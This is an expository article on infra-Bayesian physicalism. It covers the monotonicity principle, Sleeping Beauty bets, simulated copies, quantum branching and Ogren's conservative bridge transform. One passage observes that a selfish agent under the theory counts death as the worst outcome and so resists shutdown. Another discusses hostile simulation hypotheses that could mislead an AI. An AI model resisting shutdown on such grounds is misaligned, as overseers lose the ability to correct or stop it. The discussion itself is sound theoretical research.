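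A copy that lives out its full life fits only one destiny, so its loss is the loss of that life. A copy that stops early gets the loss of the worst life it could have gone on to live. When there are several copies, the overall loss is the lowest loss among them. If one copy has a loss of 2 and another a loss of 5, the overall loss is 2, and reducing the 5 to a 3 would not change it.

Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary. The 2021 theory does require the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never makes an outcome worse. Adding up the values of the different histories can also satisfy the principle, and the choice between the two rules greatly affects how the agent bets.

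### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga popularized in 2000, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes without knowing the day, what probability should she give to heads?

Halfers say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake, so she has learned nothing new. Thirders say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings follow heads. Elga's own argument for 1/3 has two steps. First, if the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. Second, if someone tells her that it is Monday, heads and tails are equally likely, since the experimenters could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. The three possible situations (Monday with heads, Monday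 with tails, Tuesday with tails) are therefore equally likely, and only one has heads.

According to Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, if Beauty is a halfer and follows the ordinary rules of probability, learning that it is Monday raises her probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. "Double halfers" keep it at 1/2, but they have to redefine conditional probability.

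Bets don't settle the matter, because Beauty bets twice after tails, and Barlow notes that the result depends on how she regards the gains and losses of her other copies. Armstrong (2017) focuses on this dependence in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. He looks for the correct decision without first calculating a probability, and shows that selfish and altruistic agents decide differently. A physicalist agent also decides without this step. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 paper doesn't cover Sleeping Beauty, so the bets below are derived here from its definitions.

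Each time Beauty wakes, she can stake 1 to win $g$ if the coin landed tails. She sees the result immediately, and for simplicity, her loss doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards.

Suppose first that the two wakings are indistinguishable. After tails, the universe runs her code twice on the same history, which counts once. If she always bets, a selfish Beauty expects

$$\tfrac12 g-\tfrac12$$

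so she bets only if $g$ exceeds 1, as a halfer would. If the money goes to a charity and she cares about the total, tails brings in $2g$, and she expects

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2g-\tfrac12=g-\tfrac12$$

The bet is then worth taking for any $g$ above 0.5, which is the thirder's threshold. At $g=0.7$ the selfish Beauty expects to lose 0.15 and declines, while the charitable one expects to gain 0.2 and accepts. They have the same beliefs about the coin and which computations the universe runs, and differ only in what they value.

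With a calendar on the wall, Beauty can bet differently on each day. A Tuesday bet is certain to win, because she wakes on Tuesday only after tails. Under the best-off rule, that bet secures a gain of $g$ whenever the coin lands tails, and a second win on Monday adds nothing. After heads, a Monday bet loses the stake. At $g=3$, betting on both days is worth $\tfrac12\cdot3-\tfrac12=1$, while betting only on Tuesday is worth 1.5. She therefore refuses the Monday bet, however large the prize.

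No plausible probability for heads explains this refusal. Even a halfer who thinks on Monday that heads has a probability of 2/3 would accept at $g=3$, with an expected gain of $\tfrac13\cdot3-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$. The cause is the rule for combining copies. If Beauty instead adds up the results of distinct histories, betting on both days is worth $\tfrac12\cdot6-\tfrac12=2.5$, and she accepts. (To respect monotonicity, each waking must also have some base value, so that even a losing one is better than none. Her bets don't affect how often she wakes, so this doesn't alter her choice.)

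### Small differences between wakings

Neal thinks exactly identical wakings are arguably impossible. A fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and Beauty's pulse will differ slightly. The exact experience she is having now had two chances to occur if the coin landed tails and only one if it landed heads, so his rule gives heads a probability of 1/3. If the wakings were identical, the same rule would give 1/2, since someone with her memories would exist either way.

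A physicalist Beauty who adds up distinct histories bets exactly as she would under Neal's rule. She weights each history by the probability that the universe runs her code on it, which is the probability that someone with those memories exists. With enough small differences, she bets whenever $g$ exceeds 0.5.

The best-off rule leads to odder behaviour. Suppose the fly is the only difference and is equally likely to crawl up or down at each waking. At $g=0.7$, always betting is worth $-0.15$ and never betting is worth 0. But suppose she bets only when the fly crawls up. After heads, she loses her stake half the time. After tails, the fly crawls up on at least one of the two days with probability 0.75, and one winning copy is all she needs. The plan is worth

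$$\tfrac12(0.75\times0.7)-\tfrac12(0.5\times1)=0.0125$$

and is the best available. Beauty lets a fly decide, though she knows that it has nothing to do with the coin.

Neal also defends the thirder answer by adding a Prince, who sleeps in the same room and wakes on both days whatever the coin does. When he finds Beauty awake, he reasons that this had probability 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails, so heads now has probability 1/3. Beauty has the same information, so she should agree with him. A physicalist can accept that they should agree without accepting the answer of 1/3. After heads, the universe still runs the Prince on the history "Beauty is awake", on Monday. If his wakings with Beauty are otherwise identical, that history counts once after either result, and a selfish Prince who bets only when he sees her also needs $g$ above 1. His probability of 1/2 given heads comes from treating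 his present waking as a random draw from his two wakings, which the theory doesn't do.

The blog post *Anthropics* objects that Neal's rule is inconsistent over time. Suppose the universe contains either one copy of you or 1,000, with equal probability, and every copy is about to see a long string of random bits. Beforehand, all the copies have the same memories, so the rule leaves the odds even. Afterwards, the string you saw is about 1,000 times more likely to have appeared in the larger universe, so the odds become about 1,000 to one in its favour. You could have predicted this shift with certainty before seeing the bits. If the copies then forget most of the bits, the odds move back toward even.

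A physicalist agent that adds up histories changes its bets in the same way, but it chooses its whole policy in advance and so never departs from its plan. If all the copies win a bet before they see any bits, there is one history of winning, but if they win the same bet afterwards, there are up to a thousand such histories, and this agent values them separately.

Another blog post, *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*, suggests that the difficulty lies in asking for a probability at all. In its version, nobody loses any memories. After heads, Beauty wakes in Room 1. After tails, the experimenters duplicate her, and one copy wakes in Room 1 and the other in Room 2. She learns her room number a day later. Ordinary reasoning gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, 1/2 once she sees Room 1, and 0 once she sees Room 2. For the Sunday probability to be the weighted average of the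 later two, she would have to be certain of seeing Room 1, but she could also see Room 2.

The post traces the conflict to treating the rooms as mutually exclusive. From the outside, someone sees Room 1 with probability 1, and someone sees Room 2 with probability 1/2. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because both events can happen. A physicalist agent uses only these outside probabilities, so the conflict doesn't arise.

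### Simulated copies

The physicalist loss doesn't depend on what a computation runs on. Filan described two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical universe, and another that runs on classical mechanics and contains a simulation of a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that the loss can't really distinguish between them. An agent that wants a hot bath is equally satisfied if someone runs its source code on the inputs it would receive in a hot bath.

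As with the fair rule, a simulation that follows the agent from its first observation counts among the agent's experiences, but one that starts halfway with invented memories doesn't.

A physicalist agent gives a million simulations of one history no more weight than one. This weakens a common reason for suspecting that we live in a simulation, which is that simulated people might vastly outnumber the rest. If a universe contains both an original and a simulation with the same history, there is no further fact about which of them the agent is, and its policy determines what both do.

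Predictors cause more trouble. Suppose a predictor simulates an agent in front of a box full of money to find out whether it would also take an extra thousand dollars. The simulated agent takes the extra money, so the predictor leaves the real box empty. A Cartesian agent counts only the outcome with the empty box, while a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated history too. If the simulation continues until the simulated agent has spent the money, that copy is the best off, and its outcome determines the agent's loss.

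Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artifact and list two possible remedies for future work. The first relies on the predictor stopping the simulation once it has its answer. The simulated history then ends early, the formula assigns it the loss of its worst continuation, and the copy at the real box determines the loss. The second is a loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality". It would have to identify the baseline in terms of computations, because the loss is defined only over computations.

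### Hostile simulations

Christiano's attack on Solomonoff induction depends on a simulation hypothesis having a shorter bridge rule than the true hypothesis. Physicalist hypotheses have no bridge rules, so a simulation hypothesis can't gain this advantage. Kosoy and Appel conclude that hostile simulation hypotheses remain possible but are no longer overwhelmingly likely compared with the true one.

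Kosoy and Appel suggest that this should allow a defence by "consensus" (roughly, acting on a prediction only when all the leading hypotheses agree on it). Such a defence depends heavily on how large an advantage the simulation hypothesis still has over the truth. With the 100-bit advantage of Kosoy's example, the truth would be very unlikely to make any list of leading hypotheses. With a 10-bit advantage, the simulation hypothesis outweighs the truth by only about 1,000 to one, and the agent could feasibly keep it on the list. These figures are only illustrations. Nobody has calculated the advantage that remains under physicalism, and Kosoy and Appel didn't specify a consensus algorithm.

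Kosoy also hopes for a theorem that would rule out the attack more directly. Robert Aumann proved that two rational agents with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Kosoy told Filan that Cartesian agents don't share a prior in the relevant sense, because each defines its prior from its own point of view. An AI can therefore become convinced that it is in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, has no reason to think so. Physicalist agents in the same universe don't privilege their own points of view, and Kosoy conjectures that a version of Aumann's theorem holds for them. If it does, the AI could reach that conclusion only if its user should reach it too.

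## Can extra copies be bad, and which copy should an agent expect to be?

In the 2021 theory, a selfish agent never loses anything by being copied. The theory's rule is that the best-off copy determines the loss, but any other rule that Kosoy and Appel allow would have the same effect. This is because of the bridge transform, the operation used to identify which computations a universe runs.

### Why the transform never rules out that a program runs

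For a switched-off laptop, the label $\alpha=\{0,1\}$ ("not running") passes the transform's test, but if the output is 0, $\alpha=\{0\}$ ("running") passes too. The test deletes the case where the output is changed to 1, because 1 is outside $\alpha$, and every belief allows the empty remainder. Shrinking $\alpha$ only causes more deletions. Kosoy and Appel proved that whenever the transform allows a set $\alpha$, it also allows every subset that contains the actual outputs. A smaller set means that the physical world settles more outputs, so the transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't.

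Kosoy and Appel accept this because they want a more detailed description of the world to narrow an agent's uncertainty, never to introduce a possibility that a rougher description had excluded. For example, a description of a room in terms of furniture may show no trace of a program, while a description in terms of atoms reveals a tiny computer running it in a chair leg. The furniture description therefore has to leave open the possibility that the program is running.

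Combined with worst-case choice, this limits which preferences can affect an agent's choices. Suppose a program adds 10 to the agent's loss if it runs, and switching off the only machine known to run it adds 1. If the agent leaves the machine on, its loss is 10. If it switches the machine off, its belief still allows the program to be running somewhere unseen, so its worst-case loss is 11. It therefore leaves the machine on.

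Kosoy and Appel proved the general version. An agent with any loss function $L$ evaluates its beliefs exactly as if it had the loss function

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\beta\subseteq\alpha,\;y\in\beta}L(y,\beta)$$

The sets $\beta$ determine at least as many outputs as $\alpha$ does, so $L^{\max}$ never increases when more computations run. The monotonicity principle requires loss functions to have this form from the start. Kosoy and Appel adopt it because the agent acts on $L^{\max}$ anyway.

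Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, a red room and a green room. Its losses must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green})\ge L(\text{both})$$

The agent can still greatly prefer green to red. For example, its losses could be 10 for neither room, 8 for red only, 1 for green only and 1 for both. But however unpleasant the red room is, the agent can't rank it below having no experience at all, and it can't prefer having a copy only in the green room to having copies in both.

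For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about the wider world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it, and creating a separate world full of misery is never a loss. The agent still avoids pain if the alternative is a life without it, but it can't prefer that a painful life not happen at all.

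### Four responses and an estimate of the harm

People can easily imagine lives worse than no life. A year after publication, Kosoy considered the theory's clash with human preferences the strongest objection to it. She and Appel had offered four responses in 2021, listed roughly in order of plausibility.

Their first suggestion was that perfect physicalists obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating the mind as metaphysically special. If so, we would need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with an extra component that predicts which of several copies "I" will experience being.

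They also considered that the formalism may be wrong. They knew of a simple fix, which is to keep only the cases in which as few computations run as possible. But it would make the formalism incompatible with finer descriptions, and they expected that to damage the agent's ability to learn.

A third idea was that nobody can be certain what death is like, because an agent facing death has never died before. An agent with an open-minded prior gives some probability to an afterlife, so death looks better than the worst case. On this view, someone who prefers death to torture has a prior biased against believing in death. That is hard to accept for someone who prefers death because they are sure it is the end.

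The last response was to accept the odd consequences.

Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm an AI would do if it learned a user's loss function and then followed the monotone version of it. They found two kinds of error. The AI might choose a future worse than destruction when it could have chosen destruction, but they argued that something must already have gone terribly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. They saw little incentive for this unless the AI had to compromise between users. It could then build one world for Alice and another for Bob, and Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities. They concluded that the principle might not cause egregious harm in practice, but they could easily have overlooked something.

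### Is physicalism to blame?

David Matolcsi, a critic of the principle, argues that it follows from infra-Bayesianism in general if we also assume, as many people find reasonable, that the badness of torturing $n$ identical copies of a person in the same way grows more slowly than $n$. In his example, an agent can create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. An agent that plans for the worst assumes that everything it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, already contains vast numbers of copies of this torture, so one more copy adds almost no badness. It doesn't assume the same about the ice cream, because hidden ice creams would make the world better.

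Suppose that $n$ copies of the torture are $1{,}000{,}000\sqrt n$ times as bad as the ice cream is good. If $10^{14}$ hidden copies already exist, one more adds only about $1{,}000{,}000/(2\times10^7)=0.05$ times as much harm as the ice cream adds good, so the agent accepts the deal. A Bayesian in a large universe may also expect many hidden tortures, but has no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams.

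Kosoy replied that the conclusion requires hypotheses that allow anything at all to be running somewhere. Her physicalist theory has such hypotheses, but infra-Bayesianism in general doesn't need them. The reply seems right, since an agent whose hypotheses limit what quarks can contain would refuse the deal, but it doesn't answer the objection to the physicalist theory. Kosoy defended that theory's permissiveness by conjecturing that good behaviour under finer descriptions matters for learning, though she said it was not yet known whether this is necessary.

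In ordinary infra-Bayesianism, counting every copy in full would avoid Matolcsi's conclusion. A physicalist agent can't do this because the number of identical copies has no meaning for it.

### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a revision of the theory with mathematics by Kosoy. The paper calls the 2021 operation the liberal bridge transform and replaces it with a conservative one, which lets an agent conclude that a program isn't running.

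The construction starts from the liberal transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, whose members are weightings of triples $(y,\alpha,x)$. One weighting ranks above another if we can get to it by moving weight from smaller sets $\alpha$ to larger ones, or by adding weight. Higher weightings therefore have fewer running computations. The conservative transform takes three steps:

1. Keep only the maximal weightings, which are those with nothing above them in $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$. Call this set $\Omega_{\max}$.
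2. Restore closure. If a weighting leaves the output of a program physically open, the belief must also allow the other outputs. So for every function $s$ that changes outputs, add the changed version of each maximal weighting and delete whatever falls outside $\alpha$:

$$\Omega=\{\chi_{y\in\alpha}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\omega \;:\; s:\Gamma\to\Gamma,\ \omega\in\Omega_{\max}\}$$

3. Take the closed convex hull of $\Omega$, which adds all weighted averages and their limits, and then add every weighting that we can get by lowering weights. This turns the set back into an infra-Bayesian belief.

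With the laptop off, the liberal transform allows both $\{0,1\}$ and $\{0\}$ when the output is 0. The weighting on $\{0\}$ ranks below the one on $\{0,1\}$, so the first step removes it and the agent concludes that the program isn't running. With the laptop on and showing the output, $\{0,1\}$ isn't allowed, so $\{0\}$ is maximal and the program runs. In the earlier example, the agent that hates the program would now accept a loss of 1 to avoid a loss of 10.

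Ogren proved that the transform always produces a consistent belief about which computations run, and that it leaves any such belief unchanged. The transform can therefore produce every consistent belief of this kind, including beliefs that certain programs don't run. Loss functions no longer have to be monotone, so a selfish agent can average over its different histories, care most about its worst-off copy, or want fewer copies.

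So extra copies can be bad, but only if they have experiences that no other copy has, because the number of identical copies makes no difference.

The revision also gives an agent a reason to be careful about what it simulates. Simulating a person in full detail to predict how he would suffer would make the suffering real, so an agent that minds this would use rougher methods that don't settle the whole computation. Ogren notes that such caution could interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent might have to ignore what happens on one trusted computer.

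### What the revision gives up

The conservative transform is essentially the simple repair that Kosoy and Appel warned about, plus the closure step. Ogren confirms part of the warning with a small counterexample. Suppose a program outputs 1 or 2 and the universe has only one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform makes it certain that the program isn't running. If the agent then learns by pure reasoning that the output is 1, its hypothesis excludes 2, and the transform makes it certain that the program is running. The extra information reverses the agent's belief instead of narrowing it.

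The same thing can happen with physical detail in a variation of the laptop example. If a hypothesis describes the laptop only as a grey box, nothing in that description depends on the program, so the conservative agent is certain that the program isn't running. If a finer hypothesis includes the screen, the agent is certain that the program is running. A conservative agent that wants to prevent some computation could therefore be satisfied by a description too coarse to show it. The liberal agent avoids this mistake because it never believes that any computation has stopped.

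Ogren doesn't show that learning still works despite this loss. Nobody has proved regret bounds for either version, so it is not known whether Kosoy and Appel's worry was justified. Ogren proposes looking for a list of desirable properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. This might settle whether the conservative transform is correct or lead to a better one.

### A population of copying robots

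Neither version gives the agent a probability of being one copy rather than another. Kosoy addressed that question in a separate model, which uses infra-Bayesian beliefs but no bridge transform and no search for source code. The model has a population of robots that each act and observe in the ordinary Cartesian way, and an environment that can copy them. If ten copies appear every time a robot makes a certain observation, a robot picked at random later is far more likely to remember that observation than its physical frequency would suggest.

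Her first example has two states and no choices. A robot in state 0 moves to state 1. A robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in state 0 and one in state 1. Starting from one robot in state 0, the memories develop like this:

| Step | What the robots remember | Share with 0 in third place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | none yet |
| 2 | 010, 011 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0101, 0110, 0111 | 1/3 |

The third entry is in the past by step 3, but its frequency has changed because the robot with memory 011 has two successors and the robot with memory 010 has only one. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives that entry a single probability, which can't match its frequency at both steps.

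Kosoy at first thought this might be enough to make Bayesian learning fail, but then corrected herself. In this example the frequencies settle, and a fixed rule matches them in the long run. This rule weights each move by how fast the descendants of the new state multiply, so a robot in state 1 would expect state 0 with probability about 0.38 and state 1 with probability about 0.62.

Choices break this solution. In her second example, a robot has three actions:

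- Action $a$ doubles a robot in state 0 and leaves a robot in state 1 alone.
- Action $b$ doubles a robot in state 1 and leaves a robot in state 0 alone.
- Action $c$ puts a robot in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability.

Suppose 100 robots take action $c$, and 50 land in each state. If they all take $a$ next, there are 100 robots in state 0 and 50 in state 1, so 2/3 of them remember that $c$ led to 0. If they take $b$ instead, only 1/3 do. The apparent probability of a result therefore depends on what the robots do after seeing it. This can't happen in an ordinary environment, where later actions don't affect earlier observations. The situation resembles problems in which a predictor reacts to a choice before the agent makes it.

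Infra-Bayesian agents can already handle such predictors, and Kosoy uses the same method here. She imagines an adversary that wants the robot to do badly, picks a time $n$, and guesses the robot's policy up to then. The adversary simulates the whole population under that policy, draws one robot at random from those present at time $n$, and feeds the real robot the observations that the drawn robot remembers. If the robot departs from the guessed policy, it receives the maximum reward from then on, which gives the adversary a strong reason to guess correctly. The robot also receives the maximum reward after time $n$. Because the adversary can choose any $n$, this single hypothesis covers the shifting frequencies at every step.

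Kosoy concludes that the average robot will learn this hypothesis and that late populations will do nearly as well on average as the hypothesis allows. She adds that the argument should work for any fixed way of weighting the robots. If each robot divides its weight equally among its successors, then after $c$ and then $a$, the robots that remember 0 have half the total weight instead of two thirds. Robots typical under one weighting have different memories from robots typical under the other, so each learns the frequencies that fit its own weighting. In her view, ways of counting minds are like frames of reference in physics, and an agent can be rational in all of them at once.

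If this is right, nobody has to settle how many observers a computer with thick wires contains. But much of the argument is unproved. Kosoy assumes that robots can learn the hypothesis. She expects, but had not verified, that the best result under it equals the best average the population could achieve, and gives no proof for other weightings. She also says only that ordinary Bayesian agents most probably can't learn such environments. Even with all the proofs, the result would only guarantee how well robots do on average. There would still be no single answer to which copy a robot should expect to be, because the answer would depend on the weighting.

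### Quantum branching

Quantum mechanics may copy observers all the time. The wavefunction that describes a system generally contains several possible results of a measurement. In the many-worlds interpretation, all of them happen, each in its own branch with its own copy of the observer. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the wavefunction collapses to one result, with a probability given by the Born rule.

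*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2024 application of the 2021 theory, studies a toy agent consisting of a policy and a memory tape. The agent and its environment evolve together without wavefunction collapse. The physical state is the set of results of every possible measurement on this combined system. The results of each measurement, taken alone, follow the Born rule, but the agent has Knightian uncertainty about how the results of different measurements are correlated.

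Reading the memory tape is one of these measurements. It has a single result, so the universe must run the agent on the history that the tape shows. A monotone agent does worst when as few computations run as possible, so its worst case leaves out other histories unless some measurement depends on them. Kosoy has said that this leaves one copy in ordinary experiments. Contact with the surroundings destroys interference between the branches (decoherence). She regards the wavefunction as a step in the calculation, not as something that exists. More than one copy would require something exotic, such as reversing decoherence or running a mind on a quantum computer.

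*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a counterexample to the general claim that only one copy runs, in which an agent with two actions and a single two-state particle are measured together. The claim might still hold when the agent has very many actions. The paper proves a weaker result, statistical agreement with the Copenhagen interpretation. If the Born rule makes a set of histories very unlikely, the highest probability that the agent runs on none of them is close to one, and if it makes them very likely, that probability is close to zero.

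The paper also proves that the lowest achievable average losses under the two interpretations converge over time if the agent can always get from any situation to any other. If the first measurement permanently determines the agent's outcome, the losses can remain different, because the physicalist agent typically gives the better branches more weight than they have under the Copenhagen interpretation.

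The two interpretations also support different actions in Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend believes her measurement collapsed the wavefunction, she may expect Wigner to see either of two results, while Wigner can be certain of one. In the version the paper analyses, a physicalist friend who cares about Wigner's result chooses the policy that is best if no collapse occurs.

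All of this relies on the 2021 transform, and Ogren notes that several of the proofs use monotonicity. Kosoy has said that someone needs to recheck the results for the revised theory. They may still hold, since the conservative transform is constructed to run as few computations as possible, whatever the agent wants. But the 2024 paper builds up the agent's belief about all measurements by adding them a few at a time, which requires each addition to only narrow the agent's beliefs about what runs. The grey-box example shows that the conservative transform doesn't guarantee this, so the construction would have to change along with the proofs.
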